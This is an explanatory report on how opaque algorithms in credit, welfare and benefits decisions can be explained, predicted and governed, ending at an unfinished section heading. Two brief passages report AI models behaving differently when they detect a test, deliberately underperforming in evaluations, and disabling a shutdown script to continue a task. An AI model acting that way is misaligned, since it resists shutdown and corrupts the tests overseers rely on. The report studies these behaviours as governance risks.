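# Reducing the Black-Box Risk of AI Algorithms to Make Them More Predictable to Govern

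## What makes an algorithm a black box?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see, but they cannot follow how it turns one into the other. Engineers have long used the phrase for sealed devices, and lawyers, social scientists and regulators now apply it to algorithms that help decide who gets a loan, a welfare payment, a job interview or a course of treatment. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning an input into an output. Some algorithms are short enough to work through by hand. Others come from machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a large set of numbers until its outputs fit past examples. For many of these, nobody, including the engineers who built them, can explain how a particular input led to a particular output.

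Governments care about black boxes because they hold organisations responsible for decisions, and a decision that no one can follow is hard to check or contest. According to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, financial supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the models they use for critical activities. Explaining a system is different from predicting its behaviour, though the expectation often comes with a hope that the first will allow the second. A doctor, for example, can explain a heart attack afterwards without having been able to predict it. Much regulation depends on whether explaining an algorithm helps people predict what it will do, which is still an open question.

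### Written rules and learned rules

Suppose a bank refuses every applicant whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income. Somebody at the bank chose that limit and wrote it into the code, and an auditor can ask that person why. If the bank uses a learned model instead, a training procedure searches for the numbers that best separate past loans that were repaid from those that were not. People choose the data, the type of model and the measure of success, but the search sets the numbers, so the auditor has no one to ask why each was chosen.

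Both learned and hand-written algorithms can be readable or opaque. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) puts some learned models in a "glass-box" class because experts can still inspect what the models have learned. It also points out that thousands of intersecting hand-written rules can exceed what any human mind can hold. Even when a rule is readable, reading it doesn't show how it will affect real people. The paper gives the example of a rule that declines benefits to anyone out of work for more than six consecutive months. Anyone can read this rule, but it may still shut out women who took maternity leave.

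### One loan application, three models

Miriam, an invented applicant, wants to borrow 10,000 euros. She has held an account with an overdraft at the same bank for over 20 years. She took out her first credit card three months ago. In the past year she bought four things on account, and each time the shop made a credit inquiry about her.

The first lender uses a points-based scorecard. A real example is the score introduced in March 2026 by SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that holds data on about 68 million people. It has twelve criteria, each worth a published number of points, and totals range from 100 to 999. The old method used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*. Miriam's bank contract is old enough to earn the full 69 points. A credit card less than six months old earns none of a possible 81, according to SCHUFA's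 page on that criterion. Four inquiries from outside the banking sector also earn no points, while one inquiry or none earns 99. Miriam can therefore inspect the whole calculation and work out beforehand how many points the fourth purchase on account may lose her. She still cannot work out whether she will get the loan, because banks combine the score with their own data.

A scorecard like this can perfectly well be a learned model. One common way to build one is logistic regression, which fits an equation of the form

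ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₂x₁₂

where p is the probability that the applicant repays, each x is a fact about the applicant and each b is a weight learned from past loans. The right-hand side is a plain sum, so the lender can rescale each term into whole points and print the result as a table. Logistic regression is one of two methods that SCHUFA names for its credit scoring. The other is gradient tree boosting, and that is what the second lender uses.

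A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant's oldest bank contract is more than five years old and, if so, whether there were more than two inquiries last year. Each path ends in a number. In boosting, the computer builds one small tree, builds a second to correct the errors the first leaves, and repeats this for hundreds of rounds. The score is the sum over all the trees. With 500 trees, each four questions deep, the model holds up to 7,500 questions, and Miriam's application passes through 2,000 of them. Nothing about the model is hidden from its owner, and an engineer can print every question. But no single line shows how one fewer inquiry would have affected her score. The change would send her down a different branch in some trees, and the value of that branch depends on her income, the age of her account and whatever else those trees test, so the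 same change might help her a lot without helping her neighbour. The practical way to find out is to change the input and run the model again.

The third lender pastes Miriam's file into a large language model and asks for a decision. The model has billions of learned numbers, called parameters, and writes its answer a fragment of a word at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next fragment and then draws at random from the likely ones, so the same input can produce different outputs, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note. An operator can switch off the random draw, but the calculation behind each word stays just as long. The bank's staff can read their instructions and the model's reply. If the developer has published the parameters, the staff can look at those too, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find that it is still hard to assess how the model will behave in future or where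 its limits lie. The staff often cannot access the training data.

The language model does provide a well-written paragraph of reasons for anyone who asks, so it seems the easiest of the three to understand. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that such text need not reflect the real basis of the decision, and that its fluency can give it undeserved authority. Miriam might read that her credit card was too new and have no way of telling whether the card affected the decision.

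### Three sources of opacity

Whether an algorithm is opaque, or a black box, depends as much on the person trying to understand it as on the algorithm itself. Discussions of opacity usually start with Jenna Burrell's 2016 analysis, which separates three sources: deliberate secrecy, lack of expertise, and a mismatch between how machine-learning models calculate and how people reason. The distinction is useful because a remedy for one source often does nothing for the others.

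The simplest reason an algorithm is a black box is secrecy. Someone could understand the system, but its owner will not show it. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale documented this pattern in finance and internet search. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a statistical model that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Any trained reviewer could assess it, but trade-secret protection keeps reviewers out. The law can remedy this by compelling disclosure, giving auditors access, or making an exception to trade secrecy for reviews in the public interest. Secrecy can shut out operators, the organisations that use a system to make decisions, as well as defendants and borrowers. The provider, the organisation that builds the system and puts it on the market, may not show operators how it works. In a 2024 survey by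 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the responding firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

When people lack the expertise to understand a system, the remedy is instead teaching, plain language, or a competent person who examines the system for them. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a paper mainly about soldiers, follows Burrell in tying opacity to users as well as systems, so a system can be understandable in principle but opaque to the person who has to rely on it.

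The German scorecard is a fair test of how far disclosure goes, because SCHUFA published the points and a score is just their sum. People still complained that they could not follow their scores. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) collected complaints from advice centres between March and May 2026. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (vzbv, 2026) includes one from a man with no debts and more than 300,000 euros at his disposal, who felt that his score of 695 was unfair. The federation selected striking cases, so they do not show how common the problem is. Some complaints were about bad service, such as unanswered letters. But several complainants understood the addition and wanted to know why moving house or switching to a cheaper bank should count against them at all, and one asked what his flat had to do with his finances.

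A table of points shows how the score follows from the facts, but not where the weights came from. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction for neural networks, which include language models. Prediction opacity concerns how a finished model gets from input to output, and learning opacity concerns how training produced that model. Most explanation methods address prediction opacity. The German complaints suggest that the people being scored may care at least as much about learning opacity, even when the model fits on one page.

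Burrell's remaining source, the mismatch with human reasoning, is the one that also affects engineers. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), the philosopher Paul Humphreys had described it earlier for computer simulations, where the calculation has more relevant steps than a human can follow. Kathleen Creel, cited in the same paper, distinguishes knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code carries it out, and how a particular run went. The bank with 500 trees has the code and can log every run, but it doesn't know how the algorithm works as a whole.

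Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work that puts the limit of human understanding at about seven rules or nodes. A fixed threshold looks too simple, because it also matters how the steps combine. A patient reader can manage the twelve lines of SCHUFA's table because the lines simply add, so each can be read on its own. The 7,500 questions in the tree model depend on one another and can't be read separately. Publishing them all would satisfy a disclosure law, but Miriam would learn nothing from them, and a course in statistics would not help her much. The remaining options are to use a simpler model, to approximate the complex one with something a person can understand, or to stop trying to explain its inner workings and test how the system behaves.

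### Systems that respond to being examined

All of this assumes that the system does not change while people examine it, but Rost questions this. His taxonomy covers six ways that institutions oversee AI or might do so. For each, he asks what keeps the overseer from seeing and whether disclosure would solve the problem.

| Form of opacity | What gets in the way | Does disclosure cure it? |
|---|---|---|
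| Proprietary | The owner withholds information | Yes |
| Complexity | Too much for the reviewing body to get through | Partly |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn words such as "fairness" into technical specifications, out of public view | Partly |
| Epistemic | No method of verification exists; inspectors can count centrifuges but not AI capabilities | No |
| Adversarial | The system detects the test and behaves differently | No |
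| Self-referential | The overseen organisation writes, runs and interprets its own tests | No |

The proprietary form is the same as Burrell's secrecy, and the complexity and epistemic forms develop her point about scale. The adversarial form is new and directly affects prediction. A scorecard scores a test applicant exactly as it scores a real one, so a bank that tests it on 10,000 made-up files learns something about how it will score the next real file. Rost cites evidence that the most capable language models can distinguish a safety evaluation from ordinary use with nearly 80 per cent accuracy, and that they adjust their outputs when they do. Good behaviour by such a model under test is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave in use, and even full access to its parameters may not be enough to predict that behaviour.

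Self-referential opacity is a less convincing addition. Rost grants that the problem there is the lack of an outside overseer rather than missing information. A lender that set and marked its own tests of a twelve-line scorecard would seem to fit the description just as well, which fits poorly with a scheme that ties the worst forms of opacity to the most capable systems. Rost says such a case would count against the scheme. He presents the scheme as a set of hypotheses drawn from six cases that he rated alone, and says the sample cannot separate the effects of capable systems from those of weak institutions.

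### The vocabulary, and a disagreement about it

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, as with SCHUFA's table or a single small decision tree. Explainability is a broader term for how well any model's output can be explained to a person with correct and understandable reasons. When the model is too complex to read, those reasons usually come from a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output. It may state how much each input contributed to the output (a feature attribution), or what change in the inputs would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation), such as "with one inquiry instead of four, the bank would have approved the loan". A local explanation covers one output, which is what Miriam wants. A global explanation describes the model's general behaviour across all applicants, which is more useful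 to developers and supervisors. Either kind can be wrong about the model, and its faithfulness is how well it matches what the model actually computed.

An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria, carried out by the operator or an outsider. It need not involve an explanation of the system. An auditor with query access can only send inputs and see outputs, but can still submit thousands of invented applications and count the refusals. An auditor with inside access can also examine the parameters, code, training data or documentation.

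Official documents use these terms inconsistently, and their definitions of explainability and interpretability conflict. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use explainability for why a model produced an output and interpretability for how. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reverses this, using explainability for how the system reached a decision and interpretability for why it did so and what the output means to the user. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the conflict in a footnote. They also quote American bank regulators, whose definition of explainability, "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", is closer to NIST's than to that of Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. NIST is revising its framework and lists guidance on both terms as work still to be done.

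This confusion affects anyone who buys or supervises a system. If a bank's contract requires an "explainable" credit model, a supplier who follows NIST could deliver a description of the mechanism covering all 500 trees, while the bank expected a reason it could put in a letter to Miriam. Both could cite an official source for their reading. Even an agreed definition would leave room for argument, because explainability comes in degrees. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect a supervisor's verdict on a given model to be something like "yes, to a certain extent".

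## What does predictability mean to a regulator, an operator and an affected person?

A supervisor who accepts a model that is explainable "to a certain extent" still wants to know what the model will do next. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) treats predictability as separate from explainability. Its definition of explainability, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources repeats in its glossary, covers only the factors behind a result. For ISO, predictability depends on whether people can make reliable assumptions about the outcome, according to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2023).

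The assumptions a person needs to make depend on what that person has to decide. Predictability is how well a particular person can say in advance what a system will do, or where it will fail, so the same system can be predictable to one person and unpredictable to another. If a city buys a system to decide housing benefit claims, a national regulator, the head of the city's benefits office and a tenant who has just filed a claim would each want to predict different things about it.

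### Three things to predict

The regulator writes rules for every benefit system on the market, including ones that nobody has built yet, and will never look at the tenant's claim, so it wants to know how the whole class of systems will behave. It also wants to know whether a rule will make providers and operators change what they do. Requiring reasons for every refusal may change very little if a provider can add a language model that writes plausible reasons for anything. Providers and operators would have to change more under a rule that no group of claimants may suffer more than five wrong refusals in a hundred, as long as somebody can count the wrong refusals.

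Companies also worry about how predictable regulators are. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models recommends reviewing the code's safety chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, "to increase predictability for providers". A government can make its rules predictable in this way without anyone learning how a model behaves.

The head of the benefits office wants to know which of tomorrow's claims the system will get wrong, so that she can give those to a caseworker. She also wants to know whether the system will still behave as it did when her staff tested it. It may not, even if nobody changes it, because rents can jump or a new law can change who may claim. This is drift, a change in performance because the world, the data or the model has changed since the test. Providers also cause drift when they update a model. *Practical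 Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* points out that developers who retrain a model every few weeks or months may replace it before anyone has finished reviewing it.

The tenant wants the office to treat like cases alike, under a rule that it fixed beforehand. Joshua Kroll and colleagues called this procedural regularity in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), and argued that an office could prove it without publishing the rule. Before any claims arrive, the office would publish a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital seal that hides the rule but would no longer match if the office changed it. Later it would give the tenant a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed rule produced his result. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The tenant would then know that nobody had made up a special rule for him. He still couldn't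 predict his result without knowing the rule, and he would have no protection against a rule that was bad for everyone in his position.

The office head and the tenant can want conflicting things. If the office head retrains the system every month to keep up with rents, it may make fewer mistakes, but two tenants who apply with identical papers in March and April may get different answers. Freezing the system would treat them alike, but it would slowly go out of date. A language model that chooses its words at random, like the one Miriam's third lender used, may approve a file and then reject the same file within an hour.

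### Two systems that are right equally often

Suppose the office head tests two systems on the same 1,000 claims, and each gets 900 right. One system, Patterned, is wrong on all 100 claims from self-employed people and right on everything else. The other, Scattered, is wrong on 100 claims that have nothing in common that anyone can find. The systems are equally accurate, but she would be wrong to treat them as equally good.

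To put a number on the difference, she can ask someone to forecast, for each claim, the probability that the system will get it right, and then score the forecasts. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a suitable score for weather forecasts in 1950. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of claims, f is the forecast probability that the system gets a claim right, and o is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

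For Patterned, the best forecast is 0 for self-employed people and 1 for everyone else. Every forecast matches the outcome, so the score is 0. For Scattered, the forecaster cannot tell the claims apart and has to give them all the same forecast f. The expected score is then 0.9(1 − f)² + 0.1f², which is smallest at f = 0.9, where it equals 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

| System | Forecast | Brier score |
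|---|---|---|
| Patterned | 0 for the self-employed, 1 for everyone else | 0 |
| Patterned | 0.9 for everyone, by someone who knows only the accuracy | 0.09 |
| Scattered | 0.9 for everyone | 0.09 |
| Scattered | 1 for everyone, by someone who trusts the system completely | 0.10 |

Patterned is no more predictable than Scattered to a person who has read only the sales brochure. Zhou and colleagues' definition of unpredictability also depends on who is forecasting. They fix a family of forecasting methods with a limited budget of data, time or computing power, and define unpredictability as the lowest expected score that any of those methods can reach. On this definition, Scattered might become more predictable without changing if a good statistician joined the office and found a pattern in its errors.

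Zhou and colleagues give the example of six imaginary self-driving cars, each with an average performance of 62.5 per cent. One car's performance depends on how winding the road is and another's depends on fog, so a simple curve with one variable predicts either of them quite well. Predicting two more cars requires both variables, and for the last two, neither variable helps much. They argue that, other things being equal, people should prefer the cars they can predict. For example, a passenger who knows that a car fails in fog can wait for the fog to lift.

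The office head can do something similar with Patterned by sending 100 claims from self-employed people to caseworkers and letting the system decide the other 900. With Scattered, she must either recheck all 1,000 or accept about 100 wrong decisions. Zhou and colleagues call the range of cases in which a system is predictably good enough its validity envelope. The operator defines this envelope by choosing a minimum success rate and a maximum error for the forecasts. If the office head requires 95 per cent success, Patterned's envelope includes at least those 900 claims. Scattered has no envelope, because she cannot identify any group of claims in which she would expect a success rate above 90 per cent.

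A regulator might still dislike Patterned more, since it gets every self-employed claimant wrong and may amount to unlawful discrimination. Procedural regularity doesn't help those claimants, because Patterned can apply one fixed rule to everybody and still be wrong about everyone who is self-employed. A self-employed tenant who knows the pattern can predict the error perfectly but is no better off unless the office acts on it. A system that is wrong about every claim also earns a Brier score of 0. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, so they want developers to balance predictability against the success rate.

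### Same input, same output

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. This is useful to a tenant who wants equal treatment and to an auditor who wants to replay a decision, but a deterministic system can still be hard to predict. If Scattered were fully deterministic, it would make the same 100 mistakes each time the office head repeated her test, and she still wouldn't know which of next month's claims it will get wrong. Zhou and colleagues note that, in theory, a forecaster who could use any computable function would face no unpredictability in a deterministic world. In practice, finding the right function is usually intractable.

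Cryptographic hash functions, which programmers use to make short fingerprints of files, are an extreme case of a procedure that is public and fixed but hard to predict. Changing one letter of a file changes about half the bits of its fingerprint, and cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can guess the result without running them.

The benefits office could easily run its system on a claim before acting on the answer. If the system is deterministic, the office would then know exactly what the output will be, but not whether it will be right. Running the system first doesn't help a tenant who has no access to it, or a regulator who has to write the rule before the claims exist.

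Randomness does not always prevent prediction. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. No forecaster can do better than a Brier score of 0.21 on single tosses, but over 10,000 tosses the share of heads will almost certainly be very close to 70 per cent. That could be predictable enough for a regulator who works with totals, but not for a person whose rent depended on one toss. Similarly, a language model can word its answer to a simple sum differently each time and still get the sum right. Zhou and colleagues think that for systems that people use to produce something new, it makes more sense to predict whether an output will be correct or safe than to predict the output itself.

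### Opaque but predictable, readable but surprising

People can therefore often predict a black box. Someone playing against a modern chess program cannot follow its calculations or predict its next move, but can be quite sure of losing. The model Patterned could be a boosted tree model like the second lender's, with 7,500 questions, too many for anyone to take in as a whole. One sentence about self-employed people would still predict every mistake it made in the test.

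A person can also read every line of a rule and still be surprised by what it does. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, a genetics textbook. He worked out that both had apparently automated their pricing, one at 0.9983 times the other's price and the other at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by nearly 27 per cent, and the higher one passed 23 million dollars before somebody stepped in. Anyone who had seen both rules could have predicted this with a pocket calculator, but each seller knew only its own rule, which looked sensible.

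Miriam was in a similar but less severe position with SCHUFA's table. To predict the effects of a readable rule, a person also has to know what inputs it will receive and how other people and systems will use its outputs.

### Should prediction come before explanation?

Zhou and colleagues argue that predictability should take priority over performance. They give the example of a delivery robot that fails to bring its parcel. In their view, whether anyone could have anticipated the failure matters more than whether someone can explain it afterwards.

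Several reasons for making AI systems predictable concern the people responsible for them. An operator who knows where a system fails can avoid using it in those cases. A human supervisor who cannot tell when it is about to fail gives everyone a false sense of security. Liability often depends on whether harm was foreseeable, and one proposed test is whether any available and diligent method could have predicted the harm, regardless of what the designer foresaw.

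They also point out that forecasts are easier to check than explanations. Anyone can see whether the parcel arrived as forecast, but the true reason for an output is rarely visible, even when a language model generates an explanation.

The proposed method is to train a separate predictor on a record of the system's past successes and failures. Given a description of a new case, the predictor estimates the probability that the system will get it right. An operator can run the predictor before using the system, or after the system has produced an output but before anybody relies on that output. The predictor needs no access to the system's inner workings, and it can use facts that the system never receives, such as whether a more powerful system failed on the same case. *PredictaBoard* (2025) applies the same definition of predictability to language models.

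The weakness of this approach is that the predictor learns only from recorded failures. Suppose the office head finds out that Patterned fails on self-employed people because it assumes that income arrives monthly. She can then predict that it will also fail on seasonal workers before any of them apply. With the record alone, she would find this out only after the system had wronged a few of them.

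If an opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat, a guard can look at the video and do nothing. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition* describes a more dangerous case, in which a military builds the same system into a weapon that fires on its own and there may be nobody to check. Because the weapon's users do not know what triggers its errors, they may be unable to limit its use in ways that would prevent them. The paper still argues that users with good judgment and a minimum of knowledge can often use opaque systems responsibly. But the weapon case is a serious objection to relying on forecasts alone, at least where a single new kind of failure could kill someone. The objection assumes that explanations help people forecast, which experimenters can test.

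Results are also harder to observe than the parcel example suggests. If a bank refuses Miriam a loan, nobody will ever find out whether she would have repaid it. A predictor trained on the bank's records would learn only from people the bank accepted, who may not resemble those it turned away. Rost described language models that behave differently when they detect a test. These models cause a related problem because the record of their successes comes partly from tests.

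Predicting a decision doesn't explain it. If the benefits office told the tenant that his refusal was entirely predictable and showed him an excellent Brier score, he still wouldn't know what to correct in his papers or what to argue on appeal. Zhou and colleagues have a strong case where results show up quickly and new failures resemble old ones, as with parcels or document sorting, but a much weaker one for refused loans and benefits, where errors can stay hidden and the person affected needs grounds to contest the decision.

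### How China's framework joins the two

Chinese standard-setters treat unpredictability as a consequence of opacity. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* as guidance in 2024. According to its entry on "risks of explainability", "black-box or grey-box inference" in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, makes outputs unpredictable and untraceable, so developers struggle to correct faults quickly and investigators struggle to establish who is accountable. TC260 asks developers to keep improving "explainability and predictability" together by clearly explaining a system's internal structure, reasoning logic, technical interfaces and outputs.

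Everything on that list is a form of explanation. The clause does not require anyone to forecast errors or measure how good the forecasts are, so TC260 seems to expect predictability to follow from explanation. Patterned shows that a developer could achieve predictability without anything on the list. The booksellers' case also shows that a full account of one system may not be enough to predict what it will do among other systems.

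TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that it kept the overall structure and added five risk levels and guidance for each stage of a system's life. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists explainability among the framework's technical measures, along with watermarks and kill switches. The risk level depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and on what scale (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*), but not on how well anyone can predict the system.

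The current version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026), retains the entry on insufficient explainability and the point that opaque reasoning may make outputs hard to predict. It also has a separate entry, under the safety of models, for models whose behaviour departs from what people expect. TC260 cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and of others that deliberately did worse once they detected an evaluation. Separating the two entries looks like an improvement, since a developer could explain such behaviour after the fact and still not know when it would happen again.

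None of the three versions is legally binding, but they may still constrain providers. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards only four months after version 1.0, and that some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, told China's state broadcaster that he expects supervisors to measure companies against version 3.0, and advised companies to meet the guidance before that happens (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

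## Why is opacity treated as a risk, and what harm has it done?

According to TC260's first framework, black-box algorithms make developers too slow to correct faults and prevent people from tracing failures to whoever is responsible. Other governments have similar concerns, and several have had expensive scandals involving algorithms. But in some of the best-known cases, the algorithm was simple, or most of the damage came from the policy it was used to carry out. Judging the risk of opacity therefore requires asking how each case would have gone if everyone involved had been able to understand the algorithm.

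### How opacity can do harm

A black box can repeat the same mistake for years before anyone notices. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes two checks that an organisation loses when a learned model replaces front-line staff: a clerk who sees an absurd result can use common sense, and an auditor can ask the clerk for reasons. One example is NarxCare, a proprietary American tool that alerts doctors to patients who may be hiding an opioid addiction by getting prescriptions from several doctors. Cancer patients also have good reasons to see several doctors, and according to a press report cited in the paper, they accounted for 20 per cent of the wrong alerts in one study. Doctors did not know whether the tool allowed for this, so they couldn't tell when to ignore its alerts.

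Bias can be even harder to find than error. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a model that Amazon trained on ten years of résumés. It marked down applicants who mentioned women's colleges or women's sports. The bias came from many weak signals in combination, so an auditor could not have removed it by deleting a single rule. Amazon found the bias anyway and scrapped the model, so bias in an opaque model can be detected, but someone has to look for it in the outputs.

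The people affected by a mistake are often best placed to spot it, and opacity keeps them from doing so. Suppose a shop's software wrongly recorded two of Miriam's four credit inquiries. She would ask for a correction if she knew that inquiries counted against her. A letter saying only that her score was too low gives her no reason to check them. Many legal systems give people some right to reasons, partly so they can catch such mistakes. Rystrøm and colleagues add that if the agency cannot inspect the logic behind a decision, it can't easily show that the decision met the legal requirements.

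Opacity also makes it easier to blame someone else. The provider can say that the operator chose to use the system, the operator can say that the provider built it, and the caseworker can say that the computer flagged the file. The blame often falls on the person closest to the failure, who may have had little control over it, a pattern Madeleine Clare Elish named the "moral crumple zone." Responsibility is also disputed in a California lawsuit against Workday, which makes hiring software. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and was rejected every time, once in the middle of the night and less than an hour after he applied. Workday says that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge let Mobley sue Workday as an agent of those employers, and in May 2025 she let his age-discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged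 40 and over. Neither ruling settled whether the software discriminated. Mobley could not see how it had treated his applications, so he had to argue from the pattern of rejections.

The Workday case also shows that many organisations can come to depend on one system. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse one creditworthy applicant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all ten refuse Miriam is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all use the same model, it is one in ten. Real lenders fall somewhere in between, because even those with different models train them on similar data. A readable model would also create this problem, but opacity makes it worse because all ten lenders may understand the model too poorly to notice the fault, and each may be reassured that the other nine use it. Financial supervisors worry about the same thing when banks share a supplier.

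Buyers may also rely on the provider's general test results instead of testing the system for their own purpose. Rystrøm and colleagues cite New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on outside providers' models and was supposed to help business owners follow the rules. It wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and settles the amount afterwards, so families can owe money back. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax office used a risk classification model on applications, according to a government letter in Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's official publications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the office built the model from past applications that staff had classed as correct or incorrect. The model scored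 each new application on several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

Every month the model selected the draft decisions with the highest scores, and the tax office held back payment until staff had dealt with them. Staff always made the decision about entitlement, according to another government document in Officiële bekendmakingen. But Amnesty International found that nobody told staff why a file had scored highly.

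Parents knew even less, and many who asked which document was missing or what they had got wrong received no answer. A missing signature could force a family to repay all the benefits it had received. Poorer families had received more, up to 96 per cent of their childcare costs, so they owed more. If staff had labelled parents as fraudsters and the debt was over 3,000 euros, the tax office automatically recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence, and the parents lost the right to repay in instalments. Some families went bankrupt or lost their homes. The government resigned in January 2021.

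The state was still paying for the affair in late 2026. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* puts the budget for compensation and repair at close to 12 billion euros. A court in The Hague has also held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. The ruling was published on 25 November 2026, and Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) raised it in parliament in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

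The best evidence that opacity mattered is how long the discrimination lasted and how it came to light. The Dutch data protection authority did not rule until July 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. Parliament then demanded that the government publish the model. In April 2022 a further analysis found that another indicator, which the tax office called "leeftijd-BSN" (age and citizen service number), also had a discriminatory effect, according to a Dutch Senate document (Eerste Kamer, 2024). Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those selected. According to a letter about the analysis in Officiële bekendmakingen, nobody reached the highest risk group through one indicator alone. Staff could therefore seldom have named a single reason why the model had picked a family, even with the full list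 of indicators.

Merel Koning of Amnesty International said that the black box had resulted in "a black hole of accountability". That is fair as a criticism of the model, but the cause was mostly secrecy. Anybody who had seen the list of indicators could have objected to the yes-or-no question about citizenship without tracing 7,500 branches.

Much of the harm also occurred without the model. When officials suspected fraud among 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they used an ordinary database search to find all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, and investigated them all. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that an internal investigation found the tax office had told staff to use nationality and appearance as signs of fraud. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, describes debt collectors who denied people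 a personal payment plan because they took a ticked box on a file as proof of fraud, when it meant only that someone should look at the case again.

An official table in Officiële bekendmakingen records 4,451 recognised victims among the people whose childcare claims staff handled after the model selected them. About 44,000 people have received compensation, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). If the table is complete, the model selected only about a tenth of those compensated. The newspaper NRC's sources say that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 were never victims, which the finance ministry has neither confirmed nor explicitly denied. If 20,000 people are excluded, the model's share would still be under a fifth.

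Enbergs and colleagues describe one way algorithms spread the damage further. The tax office kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Other risk models flagged any signal about a person on the list and sent it to caseworkers, and until 2019 the tax office also used data from the list to train and test those models. Being on the list therefore made a finding of fraud more likely, correct or not, and people stayed on it for an average of 4.8 years. A caseworker who saw only the flag could not know that it partly reflected an earlier suspicion.

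If the tax office had published its model in 2013, somebody would probably have stopped its use of nationality years earlier. But publication would have left in place the 3,000-euro rule and the all-or-nothing repayments, which turned small mistakes into ruinous debts.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no learned model. The welfare agency, Centrelink, paid benefits by the fortnight, while the tax office held income figures for longer periods, often a whole year. Before 2015, staff treated a mismatch between the two agencies' records as a lead and gathered more evidence before claiming that somebody owed money. Under the new system, as Caetano and colleagues explain, a mismatch triggered a letter. If the recipient did not answer, Centrelink raised a debt, which it calculated by assuming that the person had earned their income evenly across the period.

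Take an invented recipient, Dan, who earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and then loses his job. He claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100 dollars a fortnight. The system would calculate:

averaged income = (13 × 1,000) / 26 = 500 dollars a fortnight

alleged debt = 13 × 0.5 × (500 − 100) = 2,600 dollars

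Dan owes nothing. Anyone who knows the rule can predict the error for every student, casual worker or seasonal worker whose pay varies, so the system was both readable and highly predictable. Caetano and colleagues note that the assumption of even earnings was already known to often be wrong. The government eventually agreed to repay more than 750 million Australian dollars and cancel more than 1.7 billion in outstanding debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another 475 million in compensation.

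A royal commission under Catherine Holmes concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt, but the public did not see their advice. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled against such debts in 2017. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, and Centrelink did not appeal to a higher one, so other recipients could not learn that they would probably win. Meanwhile, many searched for years-old payslips to prove they owed nothing.

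Robodebt recipients could not contest their debts effectively, one of the harms people associate with black boxes, but an explanation of the algorithm would have done little to help. Someone needed to act on the legal advice, and staff needed to check each case before the agency demanded money.

### The Epic sepsis model

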